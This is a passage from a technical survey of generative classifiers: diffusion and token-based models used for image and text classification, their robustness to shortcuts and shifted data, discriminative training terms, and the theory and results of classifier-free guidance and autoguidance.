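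Converting images to tokens reduces the imbalance. Sudakov and colleagues' 256 tokens come from a vocabulary of 16,384, so an image carries at most 3,584 bits, while a label with 1,000 values carries up to 10. The label's share is then at least 0.28%, compared with 0.04% in the 32 × 32 example. Some tokens are also more informative about the class than others. The most informative were those that the model predicted when given about 70 of the 256, perhaps because later tokens are easy to guess from their neighbours. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes an extension of Diffusion Classifier that similarly gives more weight to errors on the main object than in the background.

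### Unusual inputs can look normal

A generative model should in principle detect inputs that belong to no class, such as the Finnish speech in the two-language comparison. Fetaya and colleagues found that it can fail to do so even when it classifies fairly accurately.

In one experiment, pairs of images from different classes were blended in varying proportions. On MNIST, the likelihood dropped partway between the two originals, and every blend passed the threshold for a real image in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, blends were on average slightly more likely than real photographs, and every blend passed in all 1,179 pairs. The threshold was not especially lenient, since it rejected about a fifth of real test photographs.

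Conditioning on a wrong label also doesn't make an image's likelihood unusually low. With ten classes, a gap of 20 bits between the right label and every other label is enough for 99.999% confidence, but the log-likelihoods of different photographs vary by far more than that.

They also proved that a nearly perfect density does not guarantee robustness to small deliberate changes to the input. In their construction, almost all of class 0 lies in a thin shell around a high-dimensional ball. A tiny share of class 0 lies inside the ball, along with an even smaller share of class 1. The model's only error is that it spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell.

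In 1,000 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has about 4 × 10⁻⁴² times the volume of a ball of radius 1.1. The model therefore puts almost none of class 0 inside the smaller ball and assigns that region to class 1. Its KL divergence from the true distribution and its excess error can both be arbitrarily small. But a small step inwards changes the predicted label of almost any example of class 0, which makes up half the data. The model also gives the new point a higher likelihood than the original.

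### Accuracy on ImageNet

Li and colleagues obtained their 79.1% with the Diffusion Transformer (DiT), a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. Conventional classifiers trained on the same data scored between 70.3% and 81.2%, so in 2023 a generative classifier was competitive with them for the first time on this benchmark. Mirroring was the only image augmentation used to train DiT, while conventional classifiers usually need more elaborate augmentation to avoid overfitting.

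The most striking result was on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a conventional network had misclassified them. DiT scored 30.2%, and the best conventional classifier in the comparison scored 20.8%. Li and colleagues point out that this selection might favour a different kind of classifier, because its mistakes are less likely to match that network's. On two other test sets, DiT did no better than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

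Stable Diffusion can classify images by comparing captions, without training on the dataset's labels. It reached 61.4% accuracy on ImageNet. A small version of CLIP, a discriminative model that matches images with captions, reached 58.2%, and the larger OpenCLIP reached 76.8%. Winoground tests models on pairs of captions such as "some grass in a mug" and "a mug in some grass". Stable Diffusion scored 38.5% on this test, compared with 33.0% for OpenCLIP and 25% for guessing. The two models share a text encoder, so Stable Diffusion's advantage must come from how it relates the text to the image.

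Sudakov and colleagues' 2026 comparison includes a stronger discriminative opponent, DINOv2. It learns image features without labels, and a linear classifier then predicts the label from them. All models in the comparison trained on ImageNet alone:

| Test set | RandAR (tokens) | DiT (diffusion) | DINOv2 (discriminative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.3% | 77.2% | 82.7% |
| Art and other renditions | 53.0% | 40.2% | 48.6% |
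| Sketches | 45.9% | 36.7% | 35.4% |
| Added Gaussian noise | 65.2% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| JPEG compression | 75.1% | 66.1% | 75.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 23.3% | 15.3% | 34.5% |

RandAR comes close to DINOv2 on ordinary photographs and clearly beats it on renditions, sketches and noisy images. Because generative classification is slow, Sudakov and colleagues used only 2,000 images for several of these tests, including ordinary ImageNet. With that many images, an accuracy near 81% has a margin of error of about ±1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.4-point gap on ordinary photographs.

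DINOv2 far outperforms both generative models on ImageNet-A, so the generative advantage that Li and colleagues found on that dataset in 2023 does not hold against the best discriminative methods.

### Shortcuts and shifted data

A classifier can do well on ordinary test data by relying on a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the right label but does not determine it. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* tests whether generative classifiers are less prone to this on five datasets:

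- Waterbirds asks whether a bird is a water bird or a land bird, and the background usually matches the answer.
- CelebA asks whether a person is blond, and very few of the blond people are men.
- Camelyon contains tissue images, and the test images come from a hospital absent from the training data.
- FMoW contains satellite images, and the test images come from a later period and different mixes of regions.
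- CivilComments asks whether a comment is toxic, and mentions of particular demographic groups can serve as a shortcut.

The generative classifiers were diffusion models for images and a language model for text. They were compared with conventional networks trained either in the ordinary way or with one of three methods designed to counter shortcuts. Two of these methods put more weight on examples that are difficult for a first network, and the third rebalances the classes. All models were trained from scratch. Settings were chosen using only ordinary validation data, since in practice one rarely knows in advance how the data will shift.

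The next table gives the best discriminative result in each column, and the method may differ between columns. "Shifted" means accuracy on the new hospital for Camelyon and on the worst-performing group for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Discriminative, ordinary | Generative, ordinary | Discriminative, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.8% | 96.8% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
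| CelebA | 94.1% | 91.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 52.1% | 62.8% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did best under shift on all five datasets, but their advantage ranged from half a point on CelebA to 46 points on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, they gained three points on the worst group but lost almost 11 points on ordinary data.

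According to the paper, once a discriminative model has learned the shortcut, it is under little pressure to learn anything else from examples that the shortcut already classifies correctly with high confidence. The size of the log loss gradient with respect to the log-odds is one minus the probability of the true label. If the shortcut already gives the true label 99% probability, the gradient is only a fiftieth of what it was at 50%. A generative model still has to predict the rest of the input, so its gradient does not vanish.

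Measurements on CivilComments fit this account. In the discriminative model, gradients for examples that agreed with the shortcut soon fell almost to zero. In the generative model, gradients stayed similar for examples that agreed with the shortcut and those that did not, and rose slightly during training.

A further test used the same language model with the label at the end of the text. This model also had to predict every word, but its accuracy on the worst group was 35.4%, compared with 61.4% when the label came first. Learning to predict the text is thus not enough to prevent shortcuts, and the label also has to help with that prediction.

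Model size does not seem to explain the results either. The image diffusion models had 395 million parameters and the smallest conventional networks had 26 million, but larger conventional networks did no better on Waterbirds. In the language-model test, the competing models had the same number of parameters.

Sudakov and colleagues repeated the experiment on three of the datasets, with transformers in place of the earlier networks. The results were less consistent. On the new hospital in Camelyon, RandAR kept the generative classifiers' advantage, scoring 78.3% and 76.3% against 58.1% and 53.8% for conventional transformers. The two DiT models, also generative, scored 58.6% and 52.5%, about the same as the conventional transformers.

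On CelebA's worst group, the generative models again beat every discriminative baseline in that comparison, scoring 59.6% to 63.9% while the best baseline scored 46.1%. But the conventional network with rebalanced classes in the earlier study reached 68.9%. Transformers often do poorly when trained from scratch on small datasets, so part of the apparent advantage may come from weak baselines. Neither experiment allowed pretrained networks, although people who build classifiers usually start from one.

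*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) notes that research on diffusion classifiers has focused on accuracy and largely neglected their systematic biases.

### Text classifiers by sample size and model size

Generative classifiers also tend to do well when few labelled examples are available. Ng and Jordan's two regimes predict this for simple models, and *Generative or Discriminative?* examines whether the pattern holds for transformers. The experiments cover nine datasets of news, reviews and social media posts, with training sets ranging from 128 examples to the full data. The models have 1, 6 or 12 layers and are trained from scratch three times in each setting. The study measures performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions of a label that are correct with the share of that label's examples that the model finds.

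The discriminative model was an encoder, a transformer that reads the whole text and outputs a label. Its main competitors were:

- a language model with the label first
- a text diffusion model, which learns to restore hidden words
- a masked language model, which also fills in hidden words but hides a fixed 15% of them

Only the language model that places the label before the text is an implicit classifier in the strict sense. The other two learn from text and labels together but fill in the missing label directly, without Bayes' rule.

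| Layers | Best with few examples | Best with many examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, all close to guessing | Encoder |
| 6 | Text diffusion | Encoder ahead of text diffusion |
| 12 | Language model and text diffusion ahead of the encoder | Masked language model |

The two regimes therefore appear at 6 layers but not at 1, plausibly because a very small network cannot model text well enough for its likelihoods to be informative. At 12 layers, the encoder does not overtake either type of model as clearly as the theory suggests, and the masked language model performs best on all nine datasets when data are plentiful.

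The encoder had the most reliable probabilities. On film reviews with five ratings, it was well calibrated at every sample size: its confidence matched how often it was right. The masked language model was well calibrated only with many examples. With few examples, the language model with the label first was better calibrated than the one with the label last on seven of the nine datasets. Larger models were no better calibrated than small ones.

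Calibration is particularly difficult for an implicit classifier because it adds up evidence from every word. If the difference in log-probability between two labels is too large by 0.01 per word, the log-odds for a 300-word text shift by 3, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 95%. Naive Bayes is overconfident for a related reason when its features repeat one another.

The models ranked differently on damaged text than on the shortcut tests. With 12 layers and the full training data, the encoder's F1 score fell by a tenth when 51% of the tokens were deleted, compared with 38% for the language model with the label first and 54% for text diffusion. When tokens were replaced with random ones instead, the figures were 32%, 29% and 36%. A generative classifier can therefore depend less on shortcuts and still be more sensitive to noise. Text diffusion has an advantage here because it is trained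 to repair damaged text.

Generative models may also have an advantage when labels are unreliable. In *DELTA* (2025), a diffusion model trained with three kinds of weak annotation also learned to estimate the true labels. On CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, these estimates were more accurate than those of specialised discriminative classifiers with the same number of parameters.

### Training losses with a discriminative term

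Ordinary diffusion training rewards a model for predicting the noise accurately under the right label but does not penalise it for predicting equally well under a wrong one. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) add such a penalty in *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition*. Like the older hybrid objectives, the penalty makes training put more weight on predicting the labels and less on modelling the inputs.

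Let d₊ be the squared error under the right label and d₋ the error under a randomly chosen wrong one. Simply minimising d₊ − d₋ can make training unstable, because both errors can grow without limit as long as d₋ grows faster. Dong and colleagues instead minimise

max(d₊ − d₋ + m, 0)

where m is a margin. The loss is zero once the wrong label's error exceeds the right label's by at least m. A fixed margin would be too strict for images whose noise is easy to predict and too lenient for the others. Their best version on the main dataset therefore sets m to 1% of d₊, so the wrong label's error only has to be 1% larger. The small size of this margin illustrates how little the label contributes to the total error.

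They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs of seven facial expressions. Without fine-tuning its accuracy was 26.3%. The following table shows the results after fine-tuning, with either one well-chosen noise level or 100 levels per label:

| Training loss | 1 level | 100 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary denoising | 55.7% | 83.7% |
| Denoising minus a weighted wrong-label error | 58.5% | 85.2% |
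| Fixed margin | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| Adaptive margin | 89.2% | 90.1% |

The adaptive margin raises accuracy by more than six points at 100 levels. It also makes a single level almost as good as 100, which removes most of the extra computation, although the network still has to run once per label. On a harder set of 11 mixed expressions, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 68.2%.

The best discriminative classifier still did better than the diffusion classifier on the seven basic expressions, with 92.2%, but it had been pretrained on other face images. The best one without such pretraining reached 89.7%. On two other datasets, the diffusion classifier scored about three and five points below the best discriminative results.

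Fine-tuning can improve a diffusion classifier even without a discriminative term in the loss. *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) trains Stable Diffusion to cover rarer kinds of images using only captions. With one version of the model, accuracy rose by about 2% on damaged CIFAR-10 images and 1.2% on a small version of ImageNet. It fell slightly on the original CIFAR-10 images, and it fell on two datasets whose photographs often contain several objects.

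Other methods combine a classification loss with a generative loss for different purposes. *Discriminative Flow Matching Via Local Generative Predictors* (2026) fine-tunes pretrained networks with the usual log loss and the loss of flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. In *Back to Basics* (2025), adding a classification loss to a diffusion model improved the images it generated, so classification and generation do not always conflict.

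*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) works in the opposite direction. It keeps a discriminative model p(y|x) but trains it to maximise the likelihood of the inputs given their labels. By Bayes' rule, p(x|y) is proportional to p(y|x) p(x)/p(y), and the factor p(x) does not depend on the classifier's parameters. If one estimates p(y) by averaging the model's own predictions over the training inputs, the loss for example i becomes, up to a constant,

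−log [p(y_i|x_i) / Σ_j p(y_i|x_j)]

Unlike the usual log loss, which compares different labels for the same input, this loss compares different inputs for the same label, so it also penalises a model that assigns a label too high a probability for every input. It does not require a model of the inputs.

OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, also add a classification loss, but the classes are noise levels rather than labels. Their model gives an unnormalised density p_t(x) for each noise level t. If an input x is equally likely to come from any of N levels, Bayes' rule gives the probability of level i as

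p_i(x) / Σ_j p_j(x)

Training then maximises the log of this probability for the true level, in addition to the usual denoising objective.

The extra term corrects a weakness of learning densities from denoising alone. A denoising network estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input. When clusters are well separated, the score inside each one hardly depends on its share of the data. OuYang and colleagues show that, at a low noise level, mixtures of two Gaussians have almost identical scores as the first cluster's share varies from 20% to 80%. The probabilities of the noise levels do change with the shares.

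The same weakness can affect a diffusion classifier. Suppose photographs form an indoor and an outdoor cluster, and the distribution within each cluster is the same for both classes, but 90% of class A is indoors and 90% of class B is outdoors. An indoor photograph is then nine times as likely under A. At low noise levels, the best predictions of the noise are nearly the same for both labels, so the evidence for A comes almost entirely from levels with enough noise to make the two clusters overlap. A classifier that skips those levels, or whose network is inaccurate there, would miss that evidence.

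## The implicit classifier in classifier-free guidance

A diffusion model can also use its implicit classifier while it generates an image. The sampler uses only the gradient of log p(c|z), not the predicted label. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the noisy image z most increases the probability of class c.

At every denoising step, the network's noise estimate ε(z,c) also provides an estimate of the score:

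∇ log p(z|c) ≈ −ε(z,c)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise remaining at that step.

### Guidance by a trained classifier

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained a separate classifier on noisy images and added its gradient to the score, multiplied by a strength w:

guided score = ∇ log p(z|c) + w ∇ log p(c|z)

The guided score is the score of a distribution proportional to p(z|c) p(c|z)^w. At w = 0 this is the ordinary distribution of the class, and a larger w gives more weight to images for which the implicit classifier p(c|z) is higher. On ImageNet, guidance made individual images more realistic but reduced their variety.

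By Bayes' rule, guiding an unconditional model with strength w + 1 should have the same effect as guiding a class-conditional model with strength w. But as Ho and Salimans point out, Dhariwal and Nichol got their best results by guiding a conditional model, so the trained networks were not exactly consistent with Bayes' rule.

### Replacing the classifier with Bayes' rule

Taking the gradient of log p(c|z) = log p(z|c) + log p(c) − log p(z) removes the class frequency, which does not depend on z:

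∇ log p(c|z) = ∇ log p(z|c) − ∇ log p(z)

The classifier's gradient is the conditional score minus the unconditional one. Substituting this into the guided score and converting scores to noise estimates gives classifier-free guidance:

guided noise estimate = (1 + w) ε(z,c) − w ε(z)

A single network can supply both estimates. During training, Ho and Salimans replaced a random share of the labels with an empty label, so the network also learned to predict noise without a label. Replacing 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, and replacing 50% worked worse.

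The earlier Gaussian example shows how the push varies. Let the noisy images of two equally frequent classes have variance 1 and means of +1 and −1. The conditional score for the positive class is 1 − z, the unconditional score is tanh(z) − z, and the difference is

1 − tanh(z) = 2 [1 − p(+1|z)]

| z | Conditional score | Unconditional score | Push towards +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.00 | 1.04 | 1.96 |
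| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −1.04 | 0.04 |

The guidance term is large when z looks like the wrong class and close to zero once z clearly belongs to the right one. With w = 3, the guided score at z = 0 is 4 instead of 1.

### A push that no classifier could produce

The difference between the conditional and unconditional scores is the gradient of a real classifier's log-probability if the scores are exact, but generally not if they are learned, because the network's output need not be the gradient of any function.

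Suppose an image has two pixels and the learned difference at (z₁, z₂) is (−z₂, z₁), which points anticlockwise around the origin. This cannot be the gradient of a log-probability, because the log-probability would rise all the way around a circle centred on the origin and yet have to return to its starting value.

Even if both learned scores are gradients, they may be inconsistent with each other. An exact p(z) is the average of the class densities p(z|c), weighted by class frequency, but a network estimates the conditional and unconditional scores as separate outputs. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) notes that the ratio p(z|c)/p(z) gives a normalised class probability only if the two models are consistent under Bayes' rule. Otherwise, the implied class probabilities may not sum to 1. With few classes, one could compute the unconditional score from the conditional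 ones, but this requires running the network for every class.

Ho and Salimans considered it an advantage that classifier-free guidance does not follow a classifier's gradient. Following such a gradient resembles an adversarial attack, which changes an image to fool a classifier, and the usual measures of image quality also rely on a classifier. Classifier guidance might therefore raise the measured quality without improving the images. This explanation does not apply to higher scores from classifier-free guidance.

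### Results on ImageNet

Both measures use Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the means and covariances of Inception's features for generated and real images. It is zero if they match, so lower is better. The Inception score is the exponential of the average KL divergence between Inception's label probabilities for each generated image and the mean of those probabilities over all generated images. It is high when Inception classifies each image confidently and the images cover many classes, but it does not measure variety within a class. With 1,000 classes, it cannot exceed 1,000.

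Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 images of 128 × 128 pixels for each setting. With 256 steps per image, the results were:

| w | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

Classifier-free guidance with w = 0.3 achieved a better FID than Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model, ADM-G, which scored 2.97. However, classifier-free guidance runs the large network twice per step. With 128 steps, which makes the compute comparable, its best FID was 3.02. Ho and Salimans also used settings tuned for classifier guidance, which may have put their method at a disadvantage.

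The two measures agree up to w = 0.3 and then diverge. With perfect scores and perfect sampling, the model would generate exactly the real distribution at w = 0, so FID would be zero and guidance could not lower it. The fall from 7.27 to 2.43 therefore means that weak guidance offsets some error in the unguided model or its sampler. The later rise in both measures is consistent with strong guidance exaggerating the classes and reducing variety.

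### Good classification does not guarantee good gradients

The doubts about implicit classifiers concern error rates and probabilities, but guidance depends on a gradient. A trained classifier can have accurate probabilities and a very inaccurate gradient. Suppose a classifier for the two Gaussians adds 0.01 sin(1000z) to the correct log-odds. Its probabilities change by at most 0.25 percentage points, but near z = 0 its push towards +1 oscillates between about −4 and 6, when the correct value is 1.

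Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, construct a sequence of classifiers whose KL divergence from the true label probabilities goes to zero while the gradient error grows without bound. They also prove that this cannot happen if the classifier and the true label probabilities both satisfy certain smoothness conditions. In that case, a KL divergence of ε² implies that the mean squared error of the gradient is at most of order dε, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions. Cutting the KL divergence by a factor of 100 lowers this bound only by a factor of about 10, and they show that the rate cannot be improved in general.

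A diffusion model learns the scores directly, because its training loss penalises squared errors in the estimated noise. At any image, the squared error of the difference between two scores is at most twice the sum of the two scores' squared errors. Accurate scores therefore give an accurate guidance term, without any separate guarantee about classification. This helps explain how an implicit classifier can be useful for guidance even if it does not classify especially well.

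The argument has limits because training makes the scores accurate on noisy versions of real images, but strong guidance may lead the sampler away from these. Also, when the true push is tiny, as it is at z = 2, even small errors in the two scores can outweigh it.

### Trained and implicit classifiers as guides

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared several guides on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels in *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*. They used ResNets, which are standard image classifiers. These ResNets had never been trained on noisy images, so they were given the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished image instead of the noisy image.

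| Guide | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 5.91 |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 2.97 |
| Implicit classifier | 2.43 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.36 |
| ResNet-101 | 2.19 |

A trained classifier can thus be a better guide than an implicit one, at least by FID. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the guide, because the figure for the implicit classifier comes from Ho and Salimans' diffusion model, whose FID without guidance was 7.27. Ho and Salimans' concern about fooling FID also applies to the ResNets, because they are ImageNet classifiers like the Inception network used to compute it.

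The classifier's calibration and smoothness also mattered. In tests with 10,000 images, the classifier trained on noisy images had a calibration error of 0.51 and an FID of 8.27, while an unmodified ResNet had 0.35 and 7.17. Giving the ResNet a smoother activation function reduced its calibration error to 0.07 and its FID to 6.61, as one would expect from Sahu and colleagues' theory. Ma and colleagues also weakened the part of the gradient that pushes the image away from other classes. This lowered FID from 6.20 to 5.27 in another test, but the guidance term is then no longer the gradient of the classifier's log-probability.

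*Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) gave less weight to a classifier's most confident predictions. This improved FID only from 5.34 to 5.28, and reducing the weight further made FID worse.

The two kinds of guidance can also be combined. In Ma and colleagues' tests, adding a ResNet's gradient to classifier-free guidance lowered DiT's FID from 2.27 to 2.12.

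Guidance with a poor classifier can push samples into the wrong class. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, generated one-dimensional data with two narrow classes around +1 and −1. They varied the classifier while keeping the diffusion model and starting noise fixed. With a flexible classifier, guidance pushed samples away from the boundary between the classes and into the right class. With a linear classifier at a strength of 1, many of the samples intended for one class ended up in the other. Classifier-free guidance also pushed samples away from the boundary, but distorted their paths more than classifier guidance did at a comparable strength.

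Guided and ordinary conditional sampling should agree at a guidance strength of 1. Zhao and Schwing attribute part of the difference between the two methods to an assumption that noise is added in the same way whatever the class, but standard diffusion models satisfy that assumption. Imperfect networks and finite step sizes are more likely causes of the discrepancy at that strength.

### Samples from a different distribution

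The original explanation for guidance is that tilting sharpens the distribution, concentrating it on images that clearly belong to the class, which need not be the most typical ones. In the Gaussian example, the typical positive sample is at +1, but tilting moves the distribution further from the negative class.

Guided sampling does not draw from the tilted distribution. Doing so would require the scores obtained by tilting the distribution of clean images and then adding noise. The guidance formula instead uses scores obtained by adding noise to each class first and then tilting. The order matters because noise makes the classes overlap.

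Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, proved that the two distributions differ for the same pair of Gaussians, now taken as the distributions of clean data. Let a be the share of the signal in the noisy sample, which rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished sample. With exact scores and a sampler that adds no further noise, their equation simplifies to

dz/da = 1 + 2w [1 − p(+1|z)]

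p(+1|z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2az))

Without guidance, every starting value moves up by exactly 1, which turns a Gaussian centred on 0 into one centred on +1. Solving the equation numerically for w = 3 gives:

| | Median | Middle 68% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.00 | 0.00 to 2.00 |
| Tilted distribution | 1.49 | 0.77 to 2.31 |
| Guided sampling | 2.28 | 1.76 to 2.94 |

Guidance moves the samples more than twice as far as tilting would and leaves them less varied. Most of the extra movement happens early, while noise still hides the class, and later steps do not reverse it. As w grows, the probability that the guided sample exceeds √w approaches 1, while the peak of the tilted distribution moves out only about as fast as (log w)/2. At w = 100, √w is 10 and the peak is at 2.5.

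The mismatch is clearest when the classes do not overlap, because every clean member of the class has p(c|x) = 1 and tilting has no effect at any strength. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that strong guidance still moves the samples to the edge of the class furthest from the other class. According to *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025), when there are many classes, this happens only to those on the outer surface of the collection.

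Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, showed that the result of guidance also depends on the sampler. In one example, the exact distributions are all Gaussians with mean zero. The conditional distribution has variance 1, and the tilted distribution at w = 3 has variance 0.40. Guided sampling instead gives a variance of 0.28 if the sampler adds fresh noise at each step and 0.125 if it does not. Without guidance, the two samplers give the same distribution.

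Bradley and Nakkiran also found that, in the limit of very small steps, the noisy sampler with guidance of strength w alternates between an ordinary denoising step for the class and a step of Langevin dynamics, which combines a move along the score with random noise. The Langevin step moves towards the noisy distribution tilted with strength 2w, but one step is not enough to reach it. When they used more Langevin steps, image quality tended to improve, sometimes even without guidance.

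The mismatch also occurs in models that restore hidden tokens rather than remove Gaussian noise. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) reports an example in which the samples differed from the tilted distribution at every positive guidance strength.

Errors in the scores make strong guidance riskier. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that a strongly guided sample can pass beyond the edge of the data, where the scores are poorly trained, before returning. However small the score error, there are cases in which strong enough guidance prevents the sample from returning. They suggest using the strongest guidance that does not cause this overshoot.

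### Correcting the model's errors

Sharpening alone cannot explain why weak guidance lowers FID. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) offer another reason in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*. Diffusion training, like maximum likelihood, heavily penalises a model that misses any training image, so a network of limited size spreads its distribution too widely and generates some images that resemble nothing in the data.

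The unconditional model has a harder task than the conditional model and usually spreads its distribution even more. The difference between their scores therefore points both towards the class and towards images to which the conditional model, the better of the two, assigns higher probability than the unconditional model does. This difference acts as the gradient of a second implicit classifier, which separates the two models' outputs rather than the classes.

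Karras and colleagues tested this by removing the difference in class information. In autoguidance, both models receive the same label, but the guiding model is smaller and less trained. They compared the methods on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels:

| Guidance | FID, small model | FID, large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 1.91 |
| Classifier-free | 2.23 | 1.81 |
| Classifier-free, limited range of noise levels | 1.68 | 1.40 |
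| Weaker version of the same model | 1.34 | 1.25 |

Autoguidance did best with both models. It also lowered the FID of an unconditional model from 11.67 to 3.86. Because that model uses no class information, this is strong evidence that comparing a better model with a worse one can improve images by itself.

The two models must have similar faults for guidance to help. Karras and colleagues randomly switched off 5% of the units in a good network, which raised its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. Guiding this network with a copy that had 10% switched off, and an FID of 15.00, brought the FID back to 2.55. Guidance also restored the original quality in a similar experiment with extra input noise. When one model had units switched off and the other had extra noise, guidance did not help.

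They found no benefit from using an artificially degraded copy of a model as its guide. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) nevertheless proposes this approach, which avoids training another model. At each step, it runs the same network a second time with dropout, which randomly disables units.

The results for a limited range of noise levels also favour error correction. *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) shows that, with exact scores and two classes in many dimensions, guidance has almost no effect after the early, noisiest steps, once the noisy image clearly belongs to one class. Yet Karras and colleagues observe that much of the benefit of varying the guidance strength seems to come from reducing it at high noise levels. If so, guidance helps mostly in later steps, where an exact implicit classifier might contribute little.

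Bradley and Nakkiran argue that guidance probably both changes the ideal distribution in a way that people prefer and brings the real sampler closer to its ideal. In one of their simulations, a small network had learned the scores accurately only near the largest cluster of a class. Guidance concentrated the samples in that cluster, which reduced the effect of the network's errors elsewhere.

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for a case in which the unconditional model is too simple: the class is a mixture of Gaussians, but the unconditional model is a single Gaussian. Guidance multiplies each component's variance and its distance from the centre by 1 + w. It then reweights the result towards the sample the model would generate from starting noise of exactly zero. With components at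 −3 and +3, w = 2 moves their centres to −9 and +9 before the reweighting. The formula accounts for both exaggerated features and reduced variety, and implies a limit on how far the variety can shrink. Pfrommer and colleagues found both effects in large image models.

In this example the single Gaussian has a variance of 1, so it is much narrower than the mixture and guidance pushes the components outwards. Karras and colleagues instead assume that the weaker model is too broad, in which case guidance pulls samples inwards. The direction depends on how the weaker model is wrong, which fits the finding that a weaker model with the wrong kind of fault does not help as a guide.
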